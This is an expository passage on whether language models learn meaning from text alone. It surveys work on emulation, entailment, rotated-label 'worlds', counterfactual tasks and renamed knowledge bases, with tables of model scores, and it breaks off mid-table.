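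Whether emulation is possible depends on a property called strong transparency. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can validly occur. Sums of whole numbers have this property, since "2+6" is always 8. Expressions with variables can lack it, because "x+6" is 8 after "x = 2" and 11 after "x = 5". Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation is possible for every strongly transparent language.

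### Sorting sums without knowing what numbers are

A small example shows how the proof works. A learner knows no arithmetic and sees only strings of the characters 1, 2, 3, 4 and +. It lists all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, beginning with 1, 2, 3 and 4. To represent "2+1", it asks the oracle whether each string on the list in turn has the same value. The oracle answers no for "1" and "2" and yes for "3", so the learner stops and records position 3. It also records position 3 for "1+2" and "1+1+1", and position 4 for "2+2". Two sums are equal exactly when their positions match. The search always ends because the list includes the string being represented.

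The learner could get most of this from true equations alone. If it reads "2+1=3" and "3=1+2", it can put all three expressions in one class. But a corpus doesn't show which equations are false, so the learner can't tell whether a missing equation is false or just hasn't been written yet. Two classes that it keeps separate may therefore later turn out to be the same.

The learner can now sort sums perfectly, but nothing in its records shows how many things "3" stands for. Suppose that "1" meant two, "2" meant four, "3" meant six, and so on. Every true equation would still be true and every false one false, so the oracle would give the same answers and the learner would form the same classes. Emulation preserves the relations between expressions without fixing what they refer to. Merrill and colleagues agree that an ungrounded system lacks meaning if meaning consists of picking out things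 in the world, and they ask only whether such a system could behave as if it understood.

The method that worked for sums fails when expressions contain a variable x. The expression "x+1" has the same value as "3" in a text that begins "x = 2", but the same value as "4" in one that begins "x = 3", so no single position can represent it. A better learner could store a rule that replaces x with the number most recently assigned to it. Emulation becomes impossible when an expression's value depends on something the learner can never finish finding out, not merely because the expression contains a variable.

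### When emulation becomes uncomputable

Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages with this problem. Each language consists of short Python programs, each containing a number n and a function that checks whether n is less than a constant M. M is fixed within a language, varies between languages, and can be infinite. No program states the value of M. The learner has to represent the check and the word "True" well enough to decide, for any n, whether the two are equal.

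Suppose that M is infinite, so that the check always comes out true. The learner asks the oracle about values of n up to a million and always gets the answer "equal". It would get the same answers if M were 1,000,001, so it forms the same representations in both cases. But when n is two million, the check is true in one language and false in the other, so the learner must be wrong about one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because there is always a possible M just beyond the largest n it has tried. The task is uncomputable in the sense that no algorithm can emulate the whole family of languages.

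This proof is a weaker objection to learning from text than it first appears. A person who could run the programs and watch the output would see "True" a million times and still not know M. A finite number of observations can't settle a question about infinitely many cases, even if the learner can see and touch things. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key, and a learner that has the key can emulate the language easily. The proof also needs n to be unlimited. If n never exceeds a million, a learner can keep halving the range and find the cutoff with about twenty questions. Emulation also requires making no mistakes, which people don't manage in their own language.

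Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version in which the pronoun "it" refers to an unspecified number. They expect natural language to be harder to emulate than code but don't claim to have proved this.

### Training networks on two versions of logic

An ideal learner can emulate a strongly transparent language, but a real network trained to predict text might not. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested this with an artificial language of logical formulas. The formulas combine T (true) and F (false) using "and", "or" and "not", and average about 49 tokens. The training text was 819.2 million lines, each joining two formulas of equal value with an equals sign, as in "(T and F) = (not T)". No line equated a formula with T or F alone, so the networks never saw a formula's value stated.

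Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that it was no longer transparent. The formulas looked the same, but "not T" now also reversed the meaning of every T in the neighbouring branch, and "not F" did the same to every F. They trained two kinds of network on each version of the language, both with about 87 million weights. One followed the design of GPT-2 and learned to predict the next token. The other followed RoBERTa and learned to fill in hidden tokens in the middle of a text.

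They tested the networks in two ways. In the first, they trained a probe to decide from a network's internal representations whether two unseen formulas were equal. They used a simple probe and a more flexible one that could draw on every token in the formula. In the second, which they call direct evaluation, they did no further training and checked whether the network assigned a higher probability to T or F in a slot that depended on the formula's value. Guessing would score 50% on all the tests.

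| Network | Test | Transparent | Non-transparent | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style | Simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 style | Flexible probe | 100.0% | 82.5% | 17.5 |
| GPT-2 style | Direct evaluation | 97.0% | 91.1% | 5.9 |
| RoBERTa style | Simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% | 0.6 |
| RoBERTa style | Flexible probe | 63.8% | 49.7% | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa style | Direct evaluation | 95.4% | 50.4% | 45.0 |

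The same probes scored about 50% on untrained networks, so the probes were not solving the logic themselves. Both trained networks could evaluate transparent formulas without being given any values. This result counts against Bender and Koller's claim that completing "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 had failed to do, was beyond any model trained purely on text.

The success depended heavily on the form of the training data. The GPT-2 style network reached 98.8% only when the text also included each equation reversed and each formula equated with itself. Leaving out only the reversed equations lowered the score to 92.7%. Leaving out the self-equations lowered it to about 50%, whether or not the reversed equations were included. Ordinary writing doesn't supply self-equations systematically, since people rarely write that a thing is itself.

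The drop is real, but the 82.5% is an average over five training runs of the probe, one of which failed completely. The other four averaged roughly 90%. Despite the drop, an ideal learner could still emulate the altered language under Merrill and colleagues' definition, because it is a single language with fixed, computable rules. Context-dependence made the language harder for these particular networks, and the RoBERTa-style network could not handle it at all.

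### The natural-language test

For natural language, Wu and colleagues chose to study referential opacity. A woman who wants to meet Yuri Gagarin may not want to meet the first person in space if she doesn't know that they are the same man. Verbs such as "want" and "believe" have this effect. "Speak" does not, so anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos. Wu and colleagues proved that a language containing verbs like "want" can't be strongly transparent if the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts.

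A probe was tested on GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, and BERT-large, with 340 million. It classified whether swapping a name for a description left a sentence's meaning unchanged. It scored 100% on simple sentences, but it could do that just by identifying the verb. In a harder test, each sentence joined two clauses, one with a verb that allows the swap without changing the meaning and one with a verb that doesn't, and the swap was made in only one clause. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large. With GPT-2-XL, the probe mostly predicted "same meaning", so it was right on 85.3% of the equivalent pairs and 15.5% of the others.

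This failure is weak evidence about what text can teach. In the logic experiment, the simple probe scored 50.1% on a RoBERTa-style network that scored 95.4% when tested directly, so a probe can miss what a network has learned. Wu and colleagues did not test GPT-2-XL or BERT-large directly on opacity, although a similarity comparison of the models' sentence representations also showed no sign of it. When they trained each whole model on enough labelled examples, accuracy approached 100%, though the models may have found a shortcut. Both models are also very small by current standards.

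### Entailment from sentence probabilities

Explicit equations are rare outside code and mathematics, but ordinary writing also gives evidence of meaning, because people tend not to repeat what they have just said. "I have two cats. One is orange" sounds natural, but "I have two cats. I have a cat" is odd because the second sentence adds nothing. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this observation into a test for entailment. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true.

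They begin with a very simple speaker, who picks at random from all the sentences that are true, with stopping as a further option. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Suppose that equal numbers of speakers have no cat, one cat and two cats, and that they can say only "I have no cat", "I have a cat" or "I have at least two cats". Someone with two cats has three options, counting stopping, and everyone else has two. The text "at least two cats, a cat" has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, and so does "at least two cats, at least two cats". The two are equal, so having two cats entails having a cat. In the other direction, "a cat, at least two cats" also has a probability of 1/27, but "a cat, a cat" has 13/108, because people with one cat can say it too. A learner could read off the entailment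 from these numbers without knowing what a cat is.

The main theorem uses a more realistic speaker, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who weighs how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. For these speakers the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The right-hand side compares repeating y with stopping. Repetition tells the listener nothing, so this ratio depends only on the effort of saying y. The left-hand side compares adding y after x with stopping. If x entails y, adding y also tells the listener nothing, and the ratios match.

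The converse is less certain because, according to a later erratum, the ratios can also match when y almost contradicts x. The ratios are averages over speakers with different beliefs, so they can balance out to the same value when few speakers could add a sentence but it would be very informative from those who could.

Inferring entailment from counts in a corpus would take an enormous amount of text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the entailment formula relies on p(yy), the probability of an immediate repetition, which is so rare that a model is penalized little for estimating it badly. In an artificial language with seven utterances, however, a simple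 model that predicted each utterance from the previous two separated entailed pairs from the rest better than counting did.

### The effect runs backwards in real text

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the formula on models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama families. They took logarithms to turn it into a score:

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

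A score near zero should indicate entailment, and a higher score its absence. On four general collections of sentence pairs, the score distinguished entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction. Entailed sentences were more likely to come next, whereas under the theory they should be less likely. Models that were better at predicting text generally showed this reversal more strongly. The predicted direction held for sentences whose entailment depended on "and" and "or", and mostly for those about numbers.

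This is probably because people repeat themselves much more than Grice's speakers would. Merrill and colleagues estimate that such a speaker would produce an entailed sentence less than once in 20,000, but they found about one in 400 on Wikipedia and one in 50 in a collection of news articles. About 44% of the entailed sentences they found were repetitions, often for emphasis, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, a restaurant review may list everything wrong with the oysters and then say that they were disappointing.

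Merrill and colleagues tested whether the reversal occurs because writers repeat themselves in case a reader misses something, but correcting the formula for this did not remove it. They think a more promising explanation is that writers state a conclusion that already follows from an explanation because the explanation makes the conclusion easier to take in. They present this as preliminary and acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities might also cause the reversal.

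The 2024 result shows that sentence probabilities carry information about entailment. But the researchers needed labelled pairs to discover whether a higher or lower score indicated entailment, and a learner with only text has no such labels. Sentences that follow from one another also tend to share words and a topic, which could make them likely to appear together for reasons unrelated to logic. The comparison with a baseline based on sentence length doesn't rule this out.

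### Writers who disagree or are wrong

Unlike the oracle, which always answers correctly, a corpus combines the work of people who contradict each other. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Merrill and colleagues consider an oracle that answers "equal" if at least one writer would consider two expressions equal. This oracle can give the same answer whether all the writers consider them equal or only half do. Even infinitely many questions can fail to determine which expressions are equal.

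A learner may be able to reduce this problem by working out which texts are reliable. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear together in text, as do false ones. A model that tracks whether a passage has been accurate so far can then predict the rest better. They trained a small network on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. It memorised the correct statements within about 1,000 batches of training and developed an internal distinction between true and false passages after about 7,500. In Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, putting two false sentences before a statement instead of two true ones made the correct completion about 4.5 times less likely.

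Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so the resignation in "the minister did not resign" counts as false even if the sentence is true. In their small network, "true" means whatever the training data most often pairs with a subject. A model that learned this way would treat a widespread misconception as a fact. Human raters' mistaken beliefs create the same difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière.

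### What a single utterance leaves out

The most recent formal result concerns what a speaker intends, which is closer to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. They measure the uncertainty that remains about M once someone has the utterance, and divide it into two parts:

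H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

When only the words of an utterance are available, uncertainty about its meaning has two parts. The first is ambiguity that remains even in context, which Cheng and Cotterell assume is usually small. The second is what the context would reveal and the utterance does not. If "it's cold in here" is a request to close the window half the time and a request for a blanket the other half, nobody who has only those words can expect to identify the request correctly more than 50% of the time. Cheng and Cotterell prove a general limit of this kind, which applies to any representation of the utterance, however much text went into learning it.

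One test of the ceiling used about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which left out a pronoun that viewers could infer. The ceiling for identifying the pronoun was about 93%. A rule that copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%, and six models with 2 to 14 billion weights did little better. In a second test, models had to recover the colour that a speaker was describing to a partner who could see the same three colour chips. The ceiling was 70% for the chosen margin of error, and all the models scored below it.

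Despite the paper's title, this limits the interpretation of an isolated utterance more than it limits learning from text. The same limit applies to a person reading one subtitle with the television off. It also applied to the three models in the experiment that had trained on images as well, because they received only the words. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model normally has that in its prompt. If the previous line of dialogue makes clear who has the chewing gum, the missing pronoun is recoverable from text.

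## Ruling out memory with rotated and rearranged worlds

The theorems on emulation describe an ideal learner that recovers how expressions relate without learning what they refer to. Testing whether a real language model has done something similar requires questions it can't answer by recalling its training text. Patel and Pavlick created such questions by moving the labels. A model that knows how directions relate should do as well with the wrong labels as with the right ones, just as the walker lost in the woods can infer "south" from a mistaken "north".

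### Grids and colour codes

A text-only model can't look at a place, so Patel and Pavlick wrote places as text. Each place is a grid with one to eight rows and one to eight columns, filled with zeros except for a single 1 whose position stands for a direction. They made 672 grids, leaving out ambiguous ones such as those with the 1 in the exact centre. They labelled the grids with either six spatial terms (left, right, up, down, top, bottom) or eight compass directions. Separate tests used 367 named colours with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue as three numbers from 0 to 255, so pure red is (255, 0, 0).

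Each grid prompt contains 20 labelled examples followed by a new grid that the model has to label. In the unseen-worlds test, the examples cover every label, and only the size of the grid or the position of the 1 is new. In the unseen-concepts test, the examples cover one part of the domain, such as north, east and northeast, and the correct answer is in another part, such as south. In the colour version, the prompt contains six primary and secondary colours plus 57 colours close to one of them, such as reds, and the model is then tested on colours elsewhere. The unseen-concepts test addresses the structure question more directly, because the model has to place a word that doesn't appear in the prompt.

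### One grid in three worlds

Take this grid, with the 1 in the middle of the bottom row:

```
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 1. 0.]
```

Suppose that the prompt has shown labels for the top, the right and the top right corner. The correct label for the bottom depends on the world:

| Position of the 1 | Original world | Rotated world | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (shown) | north | east | southwest |
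| Right (shown) | east | south | north |
| Top right corner (shown) | northeast | southeast | west |
| Bottom (tested) | south | west | northeast |

In the rotated world every label has moved a quarter turn, so "west" is still opposite "east". This world is isomorphic to the original, meaning that it keeps every relation between the labels. Patel and Pavlick averaged over quarter, half and three-quarter turns. For the spatial terms they swapped opposites, such as left and right, and for colours they rotated all the codes about an axis, which preserves the distance between any two colours.

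A model that has memorized that "south" appears near grids like this one would get the original world right and the rotated world wrong. If the model instead works from relations, it must use the examples in both worlds to infer which way the compass is turned and then fill in the rest, so its two scores should match. In the random world, the examples don't determine the label for the bottom, so a score well above chance would mean that the model is getting the answer from something other than relations.

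In the unseen-worlds test, if the random world's shuffled labels stay the same from grid to grid, the prompt contains all of them, and a model could learn them as arbitrary names. A low score then suggests that the model relies on what it learned about the words in training.

### GPT-3's scores

These figures are top-1 accuracy, the proportion of GPT-3's most probable answers that were correct. Chance is the score for picking a word from the domain at random.

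| Test | Labels | Original | Rotated | Random | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen worlds | Spatial terms | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Unseen worlds | Compass directions | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Unseen concepts | Spatial terms | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Unseen concepts | Compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Unseen concepts | Colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | below 0.01 |

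The original and rotated scores nearly match in every row, and the random scores are much lower. The score of 0.08 is below chance, probably because GPT-3 tends to repeat labels from the prompt, which are always wrong in this test. The four GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, scored between 0.08 and 0.14 in the original and rotated unseen worlds. The smallest gave a word from the right domain 53% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-3.

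Recall explains little of the colour result. When Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 an RGB code with no examples, it named the colour correctly 7.3% of the time. Its mistakes were reasonable, such as "wine" for "dark red". On average, its answers were 96 units from the correct colour, compared with 175 for a random colour name. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly produce equal scores in the original and rotated colour worlds, and that the natural alternative is that the model represents how colours are arranged.

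### What the scoring hides

The argument against a look-up table is sound, but the scores support it less than they appear to. Patel and Pavlick accepted partial matches, so "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". By the same rule, "south" would count for "southwest", so choosing randomly among the eight directions would score about 0.25, not 0.13.

Exact-match scores in unseen worlds are nearly as good as before, at 0.38, 0.39 and 0.14 for compass directions in the original, rotated and random worlds. For unseen compass directions they fall to 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05. The random world still scores lowest, but all three scores are below the 0.125 expected from guessing at random among the eight words. Accepting any of GPT-3's three best answers raises the partial-match score to 0.60. The paper still gives chance as 0.13, although three different guesses out of eight would be right at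 least 37.5% of the time.

Colours are better evidence because there are so many of them. Partial matching is a problem here because "blue" is always among the examples, so a model that copied the label of the nearest example would get credit for "navy blue". That model would do equally well after a rotation and badly in the random world, which is the pattern that is supposed to show structure. Exact matching gives no credit for such copying, because the full name of the tested colour is not in the prompt, and GPT-3 still scored 0.19 in the original world and 0.20 in the rotated one. It also scored 0.08 in the random world, where guessing would give about 0.003. Something besides colour relations must be helping, so the difference of 0.12 between rotated and random is a safer estimate of what the relations contribute than the full 0.20.

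GPT-3 also failed to combine directions. When the prompt gave examples of only north, south, east and west, it scored 0.12 on the four directions in between, no better than chance. It could place those directions only when the examples included at least one compound such as "northeast". Perhaps it did not represent northeast as lying between north and east, or perhaps a prompt with only simple directions as answers made it more likely to give another one.

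None of this connects the words to anything outside text. GPT-3 linked "south" to a 1 in the last row of a grid, but the last row is at the bottom only for someone looking at the page. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the colour result to suggest that the geometry of the model's colour terms is nearly isomorphic to RGB space, which is a claim about structure. Measuring that geometry in the model's activations takes a different kind of experiment. Patel and Pavlick note that a rough sense of which numbers are close may be enough for their colour task, and models can learn this from text. They add that converting richer visual input to text would lose too much information.

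### Changing a familiar convention

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) described a changed world in words and asked models to reason in it. They took 11 kinds of task that models handled well and changed one convention in each. One task was addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. The sum 34 + 28 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 4 + 8 is one nine and three units, so you write 3 and carry 1. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and compass directions on rotated axes.

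A model might fail such a task only because it ignored the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easy question whose answer depends on the new convention, such as which number follows 8 in base 9. If a model answers "10", it has used the right base, so ignoring the instruction doesn't explain its mistakes in addition.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 usually stayed above chance but did consistently worse under the changed conventions. Some arithmetic scores fell from near-perfect to near-zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues think this is because bases 8 and 16 are more common in text, which suggests the models were relying on memory. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap, but it remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

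GPT-3 lost no accuracy in Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds, but GPT-4 lost a lot in the compass task of Wu and colleagues. The tasks differ, since GPT-3 had to infer an arrangement from examples while GPT-4 had to apply one that the prompt described. GPT-3 was also right less than half the time in the original grids and could recall few colour codes, so moving the labels took little away from it. GPT-4 was the most accurate model under the normal compass convention and lost the most accuracy when the convention changed. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), which compares answers from original and altered databases, likewise treats the gap as most meaningful for models that do well on the original. Equal scores from a weak model in original and altered worlds therefore can't establish that a stronger model doesn't rely on memory.

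A changed convention can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Base 11, for example, has an extra digit to keep track of. The change can also be too easy to undo. If an experimenter makes a logic puzzle about dogs absurd by replacing "dogs" with "headphones", a model can swap the word back and solve the familiar version. Similarly, a model can convert a base-9 sum to base 10, solve it, and convert the answer back. This takes more steps and involves reasoning, but the model is still using sums it learned in base 10.

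### How newer models do

By late 2026 the best models almost always follow a changed convention if the prompt states it plainly. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that redefine a familiar word. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. When the definition was removed, both GPT models went back to the usual meaning on about 98% of the questions, so their success depended on the definition in the prompt.

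Smaller models and longer calculations still show a gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models after reinforcement learning. When a premise contradicted what they had memorised, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave eight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 120 billion weights, 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem with up to ten digits at least once. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved. Not all of this difference is due to the unfamiliar base, because the operation changed too.

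Language models have also become much better at reasoning about compass directions in ordinary sentences. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) tested them on 5,760 questions made from six templates, most of them about someone moving along a shore or around a park. With eight possible answers, random guessing would score 0.125. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the best score in Cohn and Blackwell's earlier study, 0.60, and OpenAI's o1 had the best in 2025, 0.92. Yet accuracy still varied with details that don't affect the answer, such as whether the person was walking or riding a unicycle. GPT-4.5 got every question right on five templates and every question wrong on the sixth, which made Cohn and Blackwell suspect that it had been trained on their test.

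Most of these models were trained with reinforcement learning, and some were also trained on images, so their scores can't show that predicting text alone was enough.

### The same rooms in eight languages

Translating a description should leave the answers alone, just as rotating the compass does. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, described 100 computer-generated houses in English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Arabic, Thai and German, and in a structured format that avoids the difficulties of natural language. Native speakers checked the translations. Each of 13 models faced 47,550 questions at six levels, with and without an instruction to think step by step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had these scores in English:

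| Level | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report a fact about an object | 89.2% |
| 1 | Relate objects to one reference point | 82.7% |
| 2 | Combine relations among several objects | 52.3% |
| 3 | Work out directions from another viewpoint | 26.4% |
| 4 | Update the scene after one or more events | 56.9% |
| 5 | Write out the scene as a graph (partial credit) | 71.0% |

Most models were weak on viewpoint questions. Averaged over the eight languages, GPT-4o scored 29.3% on them, and the 7-billion and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 scored 13.3% and 13.7%, so the larger version did almost no better. Pan and colleagues call the drop universal, and report that no model with more than 40% at level 0 in a language reached half of that score at level 3. Their tables contain exceptions, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 41.4% at level 0 and 29.4% at level 3 in Korean.

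The viewpoint scores also depend heavily on the format. Thinking step by step raised DeepSeek's English score from 10.2% to 42.7%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. On a true-or-false question about rotation, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% in English and 0 to 3% in most other languages. Guessing should give about 50%, so scores near zero suggest that the model repeated a fixed wrong answer or answered in the wrong format. Pan and colleagues left models with built-in long reasoning to future work, though these are the most likely to do better.

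They also tested at least three native speakers of each language, who saw the same text and couldn't take notes. The speakers scored 0% on viewpoint questions in all eight languages and about 41% on questions about updating the scene. Pan and colleagues conclude that text alone overloads working memory in both people and models. This is possible, but skipped questions counted as wrong, and people skipped only viewpoint questions and questions with several events, so they may have scored 0% partly because they gave up. Pan and colleagues plan to repeat the test and give people a notepad, which should distinguish between these explanations.

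Average scores were 24.7 points lower in Arabic than in English, and 20.0 points lower in Thai. When writing out the scene, GPT-4o scored 93.3% from English, 55.1% from Arabic and 99.4% from structured text. The houses were identical, so the models' difficulty at this level came largely from reading the description or writing the answer. Testing in only one language would have given a misleading measure of how well they handle space.

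### Choosing a domain and reading the scores

A good domain has a symmetry that moves every label without making the task harder. The compass is close to ideal. Colour is less suitable because rotating RGB codes preserves distances but, depending on the axis, can attach a "dark" name to a bright code. A knowledge base has no directions to rotate, but renaming its entities has a similar effect. The domain should also have many labels, because if the prompt includes seven of eight, a model can find the last one by elimination even if it hasn't learned how the labels relate.

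Before running the main test, an experimenter should ask the questions without examples, to measure recall, and check that the model understands any changed rule. It also helps to score a simple program that copies the nearest example's label. Chance has to follow the same scoring rule as the model, including any credit for partial matches or extra attempts. The main scores then have fairly clear readings:

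| Original | Rotated | Random | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Equally high | Near chance | The model uses relations among the labels, provided that copying the nearest example can't explain the score |
| High | Near chance | Near chance | The model recalls the familiar arrangement, or has missed the changed rule |
| High | Lower, but above chance | Near chance | The model uses both relations and memory, or the changed version is harder |
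| High | High | High | The model learns arbitrary labels from the prompt, or something gives the answers away |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | The model may lack the structure, or may have failed to understand the format |

GPT-3's scores in unseen worlds fit the first row, although these "high" scores are below 50%. Its exact-match scores for unseen compass directions are closer to the last row.

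## Testing reasoning over a knowledge base supplied in the prompt

An experimenter can rename the entities in a knowledge base, much as one can rotate the directions on a compass, but a knowledge base can hold thousands of facts about people, places and events, while a compass has only eight directions to relabel. A model that reasons from the facts in its prompt should do as well with invented names as with real ones, while a model that relies on knowledge stored in its parameters during training should do worse with the invented names.

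In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) ran this test with about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base linked to Wikipedia. They built two versions of the same world, one with real names and one with invented names, and gave language models corresponding tasks in both.

### Building two matching worlds

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample a connected graph. Gu and colleagues started from well-known entities, repeatedly added their neighbours, and kept a densely linked core. They favoured rarer relations, because a few common ones such as "instance of" would otherwise have dominated.
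2. Rename the entities consistently. A language model proposed the new names. Cities got names that sound like cities, and if Vancouver became Metronis, the explorer George Vancouver became Altheon Metronis. All dates moved by 39 years, which preserves their order and the intervals between them.
3. Write the facts as text, either as a list of triples or as prose. Gu and colleagues had a model write a short encyclopedia-style page about each entity.
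4. Compose multi-hop questions by writing a simple question for each of several linked triples and merging them into one.
5. Ask the same questions in both worlds and compare the scores.

Each step can leak information about the real world. Renaming Tokyo "Torioka" would still suggest Japan, and a mountain 8,848 metres high is recognisable as Everest under any name, so Gu and colleagues left out heights and populations. They also had the model write the renamed pages first and then put the real names back, because a model writing about Austria might add facts about Vienna from its training data. Finally, they told a model that the names on each page were false, asked it to guess the real subject, and discarded the page if it guessed correctly.

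The result was two sets of more than 6,000 pages, with 1,200 pairs of questions and 1,000 pairs of navigation tasks. Model fees came to $372. On the Mumbai page, the city belonged to the British Raj from 1858 to 1947, while on the matching page a city called Crescendo belonged to Lumeria from 1897 to 1986.

Two researchers compared 798 facts with the pages and found no contradictions, and another found nothing wrong with 30 pairs of questions. But the paper's own examples contain slips. One real-world question asks when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", apparently an invented name left over after the conversion. Another makes Princess Margaret of Connaught, born in 1882, the godparent of the German emperor William I, born in 1797. A slip like "Arathon" makes only the real version harder, so it would make reliance on memory look slightly smaller than it is.

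### A two-hop question in both versions

| | Real world | Renamed world |
|---|---|---|
| First fact | (Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver) | (Derek Veylan, place of birth, Metronis) |
| Second fact | (Vancouver, named after, George Vancouver) | (Metronis, named after, Altheon Metronis) |
| Question | Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born? | Who is the namesake of the city where Derek Veylan was born? |
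| Answer | George Vancouver | Altheon Metronis |

The question leaves out the city, which connects the two facts. To answer the renamed version, a model has to find where Derek Veylan was born and then look up whom that city is named after. In the real version, it may remember one or both facts and need no pages.

Longer questions use up to four facts, each from a different page. Some are simple chains, while others join two branches. One of the branching questions asks for an organisation that employed Johann Bernoulli's doctoral student and also had Alexander Todd's doctoral advisor as a member. The model has to identify both people before it can look for an organisation that connects them.

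Gu and colleagues scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. A model that answers just "Metronis" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. It could get this score after finding only the first fact, because the city and the explorer share a name.

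### Ways of writing a graph as text

The same two facts can go into a prompt in several forms:

```
List of triples:
(Derek Veylan, place of birth, Metronis)
(Metronis, named after, Altheon Metronis)

Grouped by subject (JSON):
{"Derek Veylan": {"place of birth": ["Metronis"]},
 "Metronis": {"named after": ["Altheon Metronis"]}}

Prose:
Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis.
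```

These forms are logically equivalent, but models handle some better than others. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models graphs of 200 facts about countries, past and present, in five formats. Choosing the right format raised overall accuracy by as much as 17.5 percentage points. JSON did best on average, at 42%. The two formats designed for linking data across the web, RDF Turtle and JSON-LD, scored 35% and 34%. They were also much longer. JSON-LD took about 13,500 tokens, compared with 2,600 for a list of triples.

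The best format depended on the task as well as the model. Formats that group facts by subject helped models count, say, a country's diplomatic relations. A list of triples worked better for finding the entity with the most links, perhaps because that entity's name appears most often in the list.

Models can also confuse the direction of a relation. When Gu and colleagues gave a model facts in both directions, it sometimes described one person as both the son and the father of another. They therefore kept one direction per page and included a definition of each relation in the prompt. Labels matter too, and *GRAIN* (2026) distinguishes numbered nodes, random identifiers, meaningful names and a messy mixture of these. Meaningful names make a graph more natural to read, but they may distract a model from its structure. An experimenter who tests only one way of writing the graph may therefore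 conclude that a model can't reason when it only had trouble reading the graph.

### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as the difference between two scores:

KA = P(real) − P(renamed)

P(real) is performance with the real names, and P(renamed) is performance on the same tasks with invented names. Performance was measured under four conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model saw only the question. In one-step retrieval, a search program used the question to select pages, which were added to the prompt before the model answered. In interleaved retrieval, the model wrote one step of reasoning at a time, and the program searched again between steps. In the last condition, the model received every page it needed, plus enough irrelevant pages to bring the total to ten.

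Each cell below gives the F1 score in the real world, the score in the renamed world and, in brackets, the gap.

| Condition | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 / 0.2 (21.4) | 19.4 / 0.6 (18.8) | 21.6 / 1.8 (19.8) | 17.1 / 1.6 (15.5) |
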